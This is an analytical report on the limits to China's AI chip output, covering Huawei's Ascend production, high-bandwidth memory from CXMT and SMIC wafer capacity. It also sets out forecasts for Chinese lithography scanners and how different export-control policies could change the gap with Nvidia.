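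Memory limits Huawei's output of Ascend processors more than any other factor. Raising capacity from 60,000 wafers a month to 100,000, with the same third going to Ascends, would give Huawei two-thirds more dies. A fall in yield from 35% to 20% would reduce the number of dies by 43%. Neither change would affect the number of finished processors, because even at the lower yield Huawei would have enough dies for 2.7 million processors but enough memory for only 1.5 million.

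At 50 working dies per wafer, SMIC needs only about 6,250 wafers a month, roughly a tenth of its advanced capacity, to make 1.5 million processors. Yield would become the tighter limit only if the process were much worse than Epoch AI assumes. If fewer than about 47% of phone chips worked, 20,000 wafers a month would be too few for 1.5 million processors, and below about a third, even SMIC's entire advanced capacity would be too little.

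### Estimates of China's output

Analysts mostly agree on how many Ascend AI chips Huawei made in 2025. Epoch AI puts the number at 800,000. Patel and colleagues estimated it would be 805,000, and they reject an earlier reported figure of 200,000 as far too low.

Much of that output was foreign-made, however. Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of the export controls, and an outside teardown of the 910C found TSMC dies and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

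The estimates for 2026 are further apart. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025). At two dies per processor, the 1.6 million dies would make at most 800,000 processors, about half of Epoch AI's estimate. A later Wall Street Journal report, which Epoch AI cites, says Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million.

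| Source | Year | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000 processors | – |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 processors | 4.5 million processors |
| Patel and colleagues, Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 250,000 to 300,000 processors | – |
| Bloomberg, from IEEE ComSoc | 2026 | 600,000 910Cs, up to 1.6 million dies in all | – |
| Epoch AI, all memory | 2026 | 1.5 million processors, 0.88 million H100-equivalents | 5.9 million processors, 23 million H100-equivalents |
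| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 240,000 processors, about 0.12 million H100-equivalents | Same |

Patel and colleagues' forecast for 2026 is well below 1.5 million, but it covers only processors with Chinese HBM. They expected the foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025 and dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models. Epoch AI thinks the foreign stockpile lasted into 2026, and Huawei designed the 950PR around slower memory. For Chinese HBM alone, the two estimates are close, although Patel and colleagues assumed a third more memory per processor.

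Epoch AI estimates that Huawei makes a quarter as many processors as Nvidia in 2026 but less than 4% as much computing power, because the average Nvidia processor is nearly seven times as fast. Even at the extremes of the uncertainty range, Huawei's total is only 6% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that output based on Chinese HBM alone could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. That estimate excludes the 950PR; if the 950PR's memory is Chinese, the all-Chinese total for 2026 is about 0.5 million H100-equivalents, or 2% of Nvidia's output.

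There is less evidence about other Chinese companies. Cambricon, the second-largest designer, is targeting 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. It needs HBM and wafers from the same SMIC lines as Huawei. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of China's AI computing output at about 80%, which implies a national total of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or 5% of Nvidia's. American Affairs gives an upper bound of three million AI chips a year for all Chinese designers, based on 100,000 wafers with 30 good dies each. But the same essay expects China to process nearly 100,000 advanced wafers a month. A full year at that rate would yield nearly 36 million good dies, so three million isn't an upper bound on what the fabs could make.

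Published forecasts for 2027 are even more limited. Huawei plans to launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that Huawei brought its training processor forward by three quarters but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand. An earlier launch adds little computing power if Huawei can't get memory for the new processors.

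Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that Nvidia's best data-centre processors doubled in speed every 1.43 years on 16-bit arithmetic, a common format in AI. That is an increase of 62% a year. If Nvidia keeps up that pace and Huawei's processors get no faster, the number of processors Huawei makes relative to Nvidia will have to grow 62% a year for Huawei to keep its share of computing power.

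H100-equivalents measure peak speed, and real workloads reach only part of it. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's processors fall further short of their peak than Nvidia's do because their software is less mature. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend processors, it could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers. But Huawei connects many more processors into one system, with 384 in a product it already ships and up to 8,192 in its next one, against 72 in an Nvidia rack. This can partly make up for each processor's weakness, provided the software keeps most of the traffic between neighbouring processors.

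### High-bandwidth memory

A processor running a language model has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly as it writes an answer. If the memory is slow, the arithmetic circuits sit idle. Reading the user's prompt involves more arithmetic per byte of data, so slower memory delays it less. Huawei therefore designed the 950PR, which moves 1.6 terabytes a second, for reading prompts. Huawei reserves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which moves 4 terabytes a second and can write answers faster.

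To make HBM, a fab first produces wafers of ordinary DRAM memory. An etching machine cuts deep, narrow holes into the silicon, and deposition machines line the holes and fill them with copper. A grinder then thins the wafers to a few hundredths of a millimetre. Other machines cut the wafers into dies, then stack and bond the dies so that the copper connects each layer to the next. One bad layer can ruin the stack. If each layer has a 95% chance of being good, about 66% of eight-layer stacks work (0.95^8), compared with 54% of twelve-layer stacks (0.95^12).

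China's main hope is CXMT, its largest DRAM maker. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) estimates how much of CXMT's capacity goes to HBM.

| End of year | Total capacity, wafers a month | For HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | About 265,000 | About 5,000 |
| 2026 | About 350,000 | About 30,000 |
| 2027 | About 420,000 | About 55,000 |
| 2028 | About 500,000 | About 100,000 |

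CXMT has the wafers to make more HBM but doesn't, partly because a worldwide memory shortage has made ordinary DRAM more profitable. The company's operating margin reached about 70% in early 2026. Wang and colleagues expect the government to push it towards HBM anyway.

These figures allow a rough estimate for 2027. Epoch AI assumes that a memory wafer takes five months to become part of a finished processor. If CXMT's HBM production grows steadily between the year-ends in the table, processors finished in 2027 will contain memory from about 3.5 times as many wafers as those finished in 2026. Epoch AI also expects Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM to fall from 75% to 70%. The number of processors with Chinese HBM would then rise from 240,000 to roughly 800,000, equivalent to about 400,000 H100s if they were as fast as the 950DT. Better yields would raise the number, but Huawei's next processors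 may each need more memory, which would lower it.

The estimate holds only if CXMT can make the right kind of HBM. Epoch AI thinks the 950DT needs HBM3, which Korean companies have made for years. American Affairs expects CXMT's 2026 output to be mostly the older HBM2 and HBM2E, with HBM3 production only beginning. 박 (2026) reports in *중국 반도체 '새 장정' 7년…DUV 장비 자립 시동* a view in the South Korean industry that CXMT will struggle to mass-produce HBM3 within two or three years. Korean companies have an interest in that view, but if it is right, most of the 240,000 processors for 2026 will not be made on time.

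Foreign HBM has covered the shortage so far. Before American controls took effect at the end of 2024, Chinese companies bought 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung shipped seven million of those stacks in the month between the announcement of the controls and the compliance deadline.

Machines are a smaller obstacle for HBM than for advanced logic. HBM needs no EUV scanner, and Patel and colleagues report that CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 and can still buy leading equipment for the copper-filled holes from Japanese suppliers. The controls cover the newest Korean bonding machines, but older ones can do the work more slowly without adding much to the cost. American Affairs reports that CXMT has had no access to American equipment since January 2025 and has become an important testing ground for Chinese toolmakers. Tighter Japanese controls could therefore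 slow HBM production considerably, at least until Chinese machines are good enough.

Analysts disagree about whether packaging could also become a bottleneck. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* lists advanced packaging, along with HBM and advanced logic, as severely constrained. Epoch AI considers packaging a relative Chinese strength, because companies such as JCET have decades of experience and the controls do not explicitly cover many of the necessary machines. Output in 2026 does not show which view is right, because the memory shortage would hide a packaging shortage.

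### Mature-node machines and the AI chain

The localisation rate can rise substantially without changing anything in this chain. Older logic fabs account for about 41% of equipment spending. If the Chinese share of their purchases rose from 20% to 70%, the national rate would rise by about 20 percentage points, but SMIC would not produce more 7 nm wafers or get a better yield from them, and CXMT would not produce more HBM.

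HBM capacity can also grow with little change in the localisation rate. If CXMT moved another 30,000 wafers a month from ordinary DRAM to HBM, it would double the HBM capacity that Wang and colleagues expect at the end of 2026. Most of the machines for making the DRAM would already be in place. The extra machines for making holes, thinning wafers and stacking chips would barely change the rate, even if they were all Chinese.

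The counter-argument is that Chinese toolmakers learn in older fabs. An etching machine for 7 nm chips has the same basic parts as one for 28 nm chips, so a supplier that has fixed leaks, particles and uneven plasma on an older line has less to fix on an advanced one. American Affairs predicts that skills from memory production, which it describes as somewhat easier, will eventually carry over to logic. It also says that Chinese etching, deposition, cleaning and measuring machines already work well with multipatterning.

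This transfer could be especially useful in China, because fabs without EUV replace some of the scanner's work with deposition and etching. Better Chinese machines for those steps could directly improve SMIC's yield. HBM's deep holes also resemble those in flash memory, where Chinese etching machines are strong. A high localisation rate at YMTC may therefore be a better sign of future AI chip output than the same rate at a 28 nm logic fab.

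There is limited evidence that this is already happening at 7 nm. TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* (2026) finds that early Chinese machines are capable of 7 nm production, but says that toolmakers lack the close exchange of data with fabs needed to reach acceptable yields. Experience at 28 nm can't fully replace that exchange, because some defects that ruin a 7 nm chip are too small to matter at 28 nm.

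Better etching and deposition also can't raise the number of wafers beyond what the scanners can print. AI Futures Project argues that, without good enough Chinese immersion scanners, China can expand 7 nm production only with imported ones, whose export the Dutch government controls. SMIC seems to have enough scanners in 2026 to make all the AI processors that the available memory can support. If CXMT reaches 100,000 HBM wafers a month in 2028, Huawei will need several times as many dies, and the supply of scanners will matter much more.

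## How long the controls can keep their effect

Forecasts of when China will catch up in lithography range from the late 2020s to the mid-2040s. Much of that spread comes from forecasters predicting different events.

### Three dates

The first milestone is a working machine that prints a pattern or makes a few chips under controlled conditions. The second is commercial use in volume, when a chipmaker runs customers' wafers through many such machines at an acceptable yield and cost. The third, and the most important for the export controls, is when China's yearly output of AI computing power catches up with that of foreign suppliers.

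Many years can pass between shipping the first sample machines and using them to produce chips. ASML shipped sample EUV machines to customers in 2006, but TSMC and Samsung were not making chips with EUV until 2019, according to Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?*. China's EUV project had not reached the first of these stages by December 2025.

The third date depends on growth rates:

years to catch up = ln(1 ÷ s) ÷ ln(c ÷ f)

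Here s is China's present output as a share of the frontier's, and c and f are the factors by which Chinese and frontier output grow each year. China's output of AI computing power in 2026 is about 5% of Nvidia's. Nvidia's best processors get 62% faster each year, as Del Sozzo and colleagues found, and Epoch AI's estimates imply that Nvidia is making about 31% more processors in 2026 than in 2025. Together these roughly double Nvidia's output every year. If that continued:

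| China's output each year | Reaches a quarter of Nvidia's | Reaches parity |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | Never | Never |
| Grows 2.5-fold | 2033 | 2039 |
| Triples | 2030 | 2033 |
| Quadruples | 2028 | 2030 |

Nvidia can't double its output forever. If its growth slowed to 50% a year and China kept doubling its own output, China would catch up in about ten years. Even then, a good Chinese scanner would not close the gap by itself, because it would remove only one limit on China's growth, and China would still have to grow faster than Nvidia for years.

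### The June 2026 forecast

The AI Futures Project wrote the most detailed public forecast of the second date with The Substrate, an online publication. Its two milestones are the large-scale commercial use of Chinese immersion DUV scanners to make 7 nm chips and of Chinese EUV scanners to make chips at 5 nm or below.

The forecast uses two methods. The first starts with the year China began developing a technology and adds the time the world's chip industry needed to bring it to commercial maturity. The second matches China's best current machine to an old ASML model and adds the time ASML needed from there.

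| Milestone | Method | Time it took elsewhere | Added to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm immersion DUV | Industry history | 30 years, from the first DUV research machine (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | SMEE's founding, 2002 | 2032 |
| | | 27 years, from ASML's first KrF scanner (1991) to 2018 | SMEE's first KrF scanner, 2011 | 2038 |
| | Product comparison | 8 years, from ASML's 2007 machines to its 7 nm-capable model (2015) | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2033 |
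| | | 11 years, from 2007 to 2018 | The same prototype | 2036 |
| 5 nm EUV | Industry history | 23 years, from the first industry consortium (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020) | The Made in China 2025 plan, 2015 | 2038 |
| | | The same 23 years | Huawei's entry into the effort, 2021 | 2044 |
| | Product comparison | 12 years, from ASML's demonstration machines as of 2008 to 2020 | The Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2037 |
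| | | 14 years, from the same machines as of 2006 | The same prototype | 2039 |

Taking the middle of each range as the median gives about 2035 for immersion DUV by either method, and 2041 or 2038 for EUV, depending on the method. The AI Futures Project calls these figures base rates, meaning starting points that a forecaster should adjust for whatever is different about China. The ranges show how much the estimate changes when the forecaster picks different dates from the same history. They are not confidence intervals, so an outcome in 2030 or 2042 would not be very surprising.

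### One company's history

The forecast is based almost entirely on ASML. It leaves out Nikon, the only other maker of immersion scanners, because ASML has 98.7% of that market. Nikon and Canon also tried to develop EUV but never brought it to market. Leaving them out of the sample makes the forecast too optimistic about China.

The two methods' agreement on about 2035 for immersion DUV is also weaker evidence than it seems. Both rely on ASML's history, and three of the four calculations end with the same event, TSMC's 7 nm production in 2018.

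That end date may make the forecast too pessimistic. ASML improved its scanners as its customers' needs advanced, and in 2010 no chipmaker needed a scanner accurate enough for 7 nm chips because none was ready to produce them. SMIC already has a 7 nm process, which it developed on ASML's machines, so a Chinese scanner maker has a customer and a specification from the start. This is probably the best reason to think that China could make the same progress in less than eight to eleven years.

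The starting dates matter as much. The industry method pairs the longer interval with SMEE's founding and the shorter one with its first KrF scanner. Swapping the intervals gives 2029 (2002 plus 27) and 2041 (2011 plus 30), which doubles the width of the range. SMEE's founding is a poor match for the start of DUV work abroad, because ASML grew out of an existing project at Philips, the Dutch electronics company, while SMEE had less to build on. SMEE's age is also a poor guide to where China stands now, since Yuliangsheng seems to have overtaken SMEE within about three years of its own founding.

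For EUV, 1997 is easier to defend as the starting year. CSET's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* dates the fundamental research to 1981–1992 and the applied research to 1993–1997, and China can read the results of that research instead of repeating it. Counting from 1981 would add 16 years and put China's volume production in 2054 at the earliest.

The product comparison deserves more weight because it starts from an existing machine. Its weak point is matching that machine to an ASML model, since a match that is off by a year shifts the forecast by a year.

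### What could change the pace

China knows which approaches worked for ASML, and it has hired people who worked there. The AI Futures Project's forecast cites a 2021 CSET survey in which seven industry experts rated skilled staff as China's most important bottleneck in chipmaking equipment, about as important as investment, blueprints and access to inspection machines combined. SMIC has already benefited from hiring experienced staff. Its 7 nm process owes much to Liang Mong Song, who arrived from TSMC and Samsung with a team of engineers. The forecast also lists repeated Chinese hacking of ASML. Stolen designs and former employees probably save more time before a prototype is built than afterwards, when the remaining problems are in Chinese suppliers' own factories.

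ASML's progress was slowed because its suppliers had to decide whether EUV would ever be profitable before they invested in it. Chinese suppliers avoid this problem because they have the state as a guaranteed sponsor. But ASML has about 5,100 suppliers and could draw on companies that already led the world in optics and lasers. Many Chinese suppliers grew out of university research and have little experience of commercial production. The state can fund all of their projects at once, but an EUV machine will be ready only when the slowest project is finished. Photoresist could be one of the slowest, since Chinese producers have less than 1% of the market even for the types used with DUV light.

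AI could speed up part of the work. An EUV machine needs millions of lines of code, and better simulation could replace some physical experiments. How much time this saves depends on the share of the work that AI cannot accelerate:

new duration = old duration × (p + (1 − p) ÷ a)

where p is the share that consists of physical work, such as polishing mirrors and running test wafers, and a is how many times faster the rest becomes. Take the 11 years in the product comparison for immersion DUV. If half of the work is physical and the rest goes three times as fast, 11 years become a little over seven, and 2036 becomes 2032. If the rest took no time at all, the physical half would still last until 2030 or 2031. The AI Futures Project does not put a number on this effect and counts it among the largest uncertainties. A forecaster who expects AI to run laboratories as well as write software should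 use a much lower p.

### Did July's news refute the forecast?

The reports that Aishengna had begun making immersion scanners came a month after the forecast. The forecast could still be right, because it is about when chipmakers will use Chinese scanners commercially at 7 nm, and no fab has announced a 7 nm product made with one.

The news should still change the estimate. The AI Futures Project had expected that in 2027 China would have a machine comparable to ASML's NXT:1950i, which it dates to 2009. If Aishengna's 2026 scanner is that machine, China is a year ahead of the forecast, and the product comparison gives 2032–2035 instead of 2033–2036. If the scanner is no better than the 2025 prototype, production has begun early but the technology has not advanced.

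A fab that split the layers of 7 nm chips between Chinese and ASML scanners would be a stronger challenge, because China's output would then rise before any Chinese scanner met the forecast's milestone. Tom's Hardware proposes judging the Chinese machines mainly by whether they make production wafers with published throughput and yield, and then by whether deliveries come close to the 20 planned for 2027.

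### Shorter and longer estimates

Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about China. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2026 that China would "for sure" have fully domestic DUV machines by 2030, and might make around 100 a year, though he said that number was a wild guess. The bank UBS expects high-volume production of Chinese immersion scanners to begin between 2028 and 2031, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026).

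Both estimates concern making scanners, and neither specifies that the scanners will produce 7 nm chips, so they don't necessarily contradict the AI Futures Project. UBS's own comparison with ASML also suggests that they are compatible. UBS judges China to be roughly where ASML was in 2004, when ASML shipped its first immersion machine. ASML took another 11 years to ship a 7 nm-capable model, and TSMC took three more to use immersion for 7 nm production. At the same pace, China would reach those two stages in 2037 and 2040. UBS relies partly on a surge in Chinese patents for light sources and lasers, and patents are only a rough guide to how well a whole scanner works.

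In a journal article that the AI Futures Project quotes, Chinese academics and industry executives, including some from Naura and YMTC, proposed a goal of stable production at 14 nm and a trial 7 nm line with only domestic equipment. If China met this goal by the end of the five-year plan in 2030, commercial 7 nm production might follow in the early 2030s, near the optimistic end of the forecast.

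Forecasts for Chinese EUV differ less than headlines suggest. Dylan Patel expects working Chinese machines by 2030, but not many, and says ASML took five to seven years to get from a working machine to mass production. If China took as long, it would reach mass production between 2035 and 2037, close to the AI Futures Project's earliest dates. UBS thinks Chinese EUV is unlikely within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks high-volume EUV is unlikely in that time but a single demonstration is possible (Lokmat Times' *China's EUV ambitions unlikely to materialize this decade*).

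ASML's chief executive estimated in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind*. If China progressed as fast as ASML had, it would reach ASML's 2024 level between 2034 and 2039, but would still be 10 to 15 years behind by then.

In late 2024, a crowd of forecasters gave a much higher probability, putting a 45% chance on a Chinese organisation producing EUV machines capable of 90 wafers an hour before 2030 (RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024)). They put a 37% chance on one producing an immersion scanner capable of 140 wafers an hour before 2026 (RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024)). Research machines and prototypes did not count. No qualifying immersion scanner is known to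 have appeared by the deadline, so 37% looks too high, though one miss is weak evidence against a probability. The organisers did not score the answers, so participants had little reason to work hard on them. The criteria set a minimum speed but no standard for overlay, so a machine could qualify without being able to make 7 nm chips.

RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* compares this crowd with a panel of experts who used the Delphi method, in which participants revise their estimates after seeing one another's reasoning. The panel was slightly more accurate and put more emphasis on how little time China had, according to ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (2026). Only the question about 2026 can have an answer yet, so the accuracy comparison is based on a single outcome and gives no strong reason to prefer the experts' dates for EUV.

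How much these years matter depends on how soon AI earns large returns. Dylan Patel argues that if the returns come soon, American companies will reinvest them in computing power and pull further ahead. He expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have about ten gigawatts of computing capacity each by the end of 2027. If the returns come slowly, China has time to build a complete supply chain and could overtake the United States.

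How long the controls stay effective also matters for proposals to govern AI through the chips themselves, such as meters that count a processor's calculations. These work best while a few companies make all the advanced chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites estimates that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. Work that began in 2026 would finish between late 2031 and 2034, about when the AI Futures Project expects Chinese scanners to enter commercial 7 nm production.

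### Do the controls speed up localisation?

All these forecasts take China's effort to localise as given, but the controls may have increased it. CSIS's localisation paper argues that the controls' main effect was to bring Chinese chipmakers and toolmakers together. Chipmakers began to buy domestic machines once they feared losing foreign ones. American toolmakers told CSIS that Chinese customers were designing American equipment out of production lines, and that their sales in China were growing much more slowly than they otherwise would have. But some of the orders they lost went to Japanese firms, which did not contribute to localisation.

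Investors have followed the same incentive. TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* describes a Morgan Stanley analysis of 229 companies that listed on Shanghai's Star Market between 2022 and 2026. About one in five of the companies that listed in 2026 worked on a technology for which China depends on other countries, up from fewer than one in ten in 2022. Of the 21 such companies in 2026, 19 were in the chip supply chain. These figures don't establish that the controls caused the shift in investment, since companies usually list years after their founding and officials can favour strategic industries when approving listings.

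American restrictions on dual-use technology between 2007 and 2019, before the present controls, led Chinese technology manufacturers to produce more high-quality innovations, according to a study cited in an article by the think tank CEPA.

A different, earlier CSIS paper makes the opposing case. A national science plan called for self-sufficiency in chips as early as 2006, and China set its targets for domestic chipmaking equipment in 2015. Research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese chip-equipment firms grew very fast before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. China also came to dominate solar cells and the machines that make them without any American controls on that equipment. Tesla's Shanghai factory buys over 95% of its parts locally, and suppliers that Tesla helped improve now serve its Chinese rivals. On this view, foreign sales and training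 can build up Chinese competitors faster than a ban does.

The solar and car industries show that China can localise production without export controls, but chipmaking equipment is much harder to make, so they don't show how fast China would have localised it. The paper accepts that American restrictions from 2018 onwards made Chinese leaders and companies want domestic machines more, but argues that later controls also cut Chinese toolmakers off from the parts and expertise they needed to build those machines.

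Whether localisation sped up depends partly on how it is measured. Bernstein estimates that the Chinese share of equipment purchases rose from 4% in 2017 to 14% in 2023 and 21% in 2025. The share gained less than two percentage points a year before 2023 and 3.5 a year after, but its annual growth rate hardly changed, at about 23% before and 22% after.

Comparing equipment under different degrees of control is more informative. According to MIR, the Chinese share of wafer fab equipment rose from 10% to 21% between 2021 and 2025. The Chinese share of packaging and test equipment, which faces fewer controls, rose from 19% to 36%. That rise was larger in percentage points and almost as large in proportion, which is hard to explain if the controls were the main cause of the shift to Chinese equipment. But packaging machines are easier to make, and fear of future controls could have affected purchases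 of both types of equipment.

Individual fabs' purchases would provide better evidence. If fabs that suddenly lost access to a foreign machine switched to Chinese ones much faster than similar fabs that could still buy it, the controls caused the difference. If both groups switched at the same rate, state policy and improvements in Chinese machines more likely explain the switch. Data from 2019 to 2024 would be the most useful, because the 50% purchase rule has since pushed both groups towards Chinese machines.

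The controls could also backfire by weakening foreign companies. The Washington think tank ITIF used an economic model to estimate that a complete break in the chip trade with China would cost American chip companies $77 billion in sales in the first year and cut their research spending by about 24%. Mainland Chinese firms would pick up only $9 billion of those sales. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* looked instead at the controls actually in force and found no substantial evidence of harm among 30 leading American and allied firms.

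Even if a control does speed up localisation, it may still reduce the number of chips China makes. Suppose that imported scanners would let China add a wafers a month of advanced capacity each year for T years, until Chinese scanners were ready. A ban stops those imports but makes the Chinese scanners ready g years sooner, after which they add b wafers a month each year. When T years have passed, China has more capacity with the ban than without it only if

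b × g > a × T

This example assumes that a is 10,000, T is eight years and g is three years. Without the ban, China adds capacity for 80,000 wafers a month over the eight years. If Chinese firms make 20 scanners a year, and each exposes 100 wafers an hour and runs half the time, b is 18,000 at 40 exposures per wafer. China then adds only 54,000 under the ban, so the ban has worked. If they make 100 scanners a year, b is 90,000 and China adds 270,000, and the ban has backfired in less than six years. At that rate, even if g were only one year, China would add 90,000, slightly more than without the ban. Whether controls help or hurt therefore depends heavily on how many good scanners China could make a year once it had a working design.

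### If the present rules stay

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is still the main limit on China's production of AI chips. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to be making 100,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2028. If CXMT reached that level and stayed there, and Huawei kept the same share of the memory and the same processor design, the number of Ascends with Chinese HBM would rise from 240,000 in 2026 to about 2.4 million in 2029. Their dies would need about 10,000 wafers a month, a small part of SMIC's advanced capacity. If HBM output doubled every year after 2029, AI dies would need about 80,000 wafers a month in 2032, equal to all the advanced capacity that SemiAnalysis expects SMIC to have in 2027. Lithography scanners could therefore become the main limit in the early 2030s, or sooner if yields are poor or Huawei moves to larger dies.

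Even after tenfold growth in three years, processors with Chinese HBM would supply about half a percent as much computing power as Nvidia's, because Nvidia's output would also rise almost tenfold if it kept doubling. If Huawei's processors also got 62% faster each year, the figure would be around 2%. On these assumptions, the gap stays wide through 2029. After that, it depends on whether Chinese scanners arrive nearer 2032 or 2038.

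### If allies ban immersion machines and servicing

A ban like the one in the MATCH Act would affect the scanners that make all of China's advanced chips. AI processors use so little of that capacity that they would probably not be the first to suffer. Suppose SMIC can process 60,000 advanced wafers a month and loses a fifth of its remaining capacity each year for lack of parts and servicing. After five years it could still process about 20,000 a month, twice what 2.4 million Ascends would need, so the government could protect AI chips by letting phone chips run short. If SMIC lost two-fifths each year, its capacity would fall below 10,000 within four years, too little for that many Ascends even if it made nothing else. The loss could be slow, since Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese fabs already use outside engineers and grey-market parts to keep older ASML machines running.

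Memory would still be the first limit, but a tighter one. The ban would also cover CXMT, which depends on Japanese machines to make the copper-filled holes in HBM. CXMT's HBM capacity might be about 40,000 wafers a month at the end of May 2027. If it stopped growing then, it could support around a million Ascends a year. That is less than half the 2029 figure under present rules, so the gap with Nvidia would more than double. CXMT could recover some of the loss if Chinese machines proved good enough, or if officials granted licences freely.

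This case holds back China's AI chips the most in the late 2020s, but it carries the most risk afterwards because it gives Chinese scanner makers the customers they lack. It would also be harder to evade than restrictions on particular firms. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that Chinese companies got around those restrictions by hiding who was buying.

### If the controls are relaxed

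One possible relaxation of the controls would let China again buy any immersion scanner, along with American machines and servicing, but still no EUV. HBM would remain the first limit, and new machines would take years to ease it. Dylan Patel says a new memory factory alone takes two years to build.

Letting China buy foreign HBM would have a much faster effect. SMIC could make enough dies for 4.8 million Ascends in 2026. If Huawei had enough memory to build them all, they would provide about a tenth of Nvidia's computing power that year, compared with less than 4% for the number it can otherwise build. The supply of dies would then limit production, and newer scanners and better servicing would start to matter.

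Relaxing the controls would probably delay Chinese scanners by taking away their makers' customers. It would have less effect on sales of Chinese etching and cleaning machines, which are already competitive and supported by the purchase rule. CSIS's earlier paper argues that no change in American policy would persuade China to stop replacing foreign equipment. Supporters of relaxation could reply that a China still dependent on ASML would be easier to cut off later. That strategy works only if Washington is willing to reimpose the controls before Chinese fabs have stocked up, and Lawfare notes that China has lawfully stockpiled equipment each time American policy became lax.
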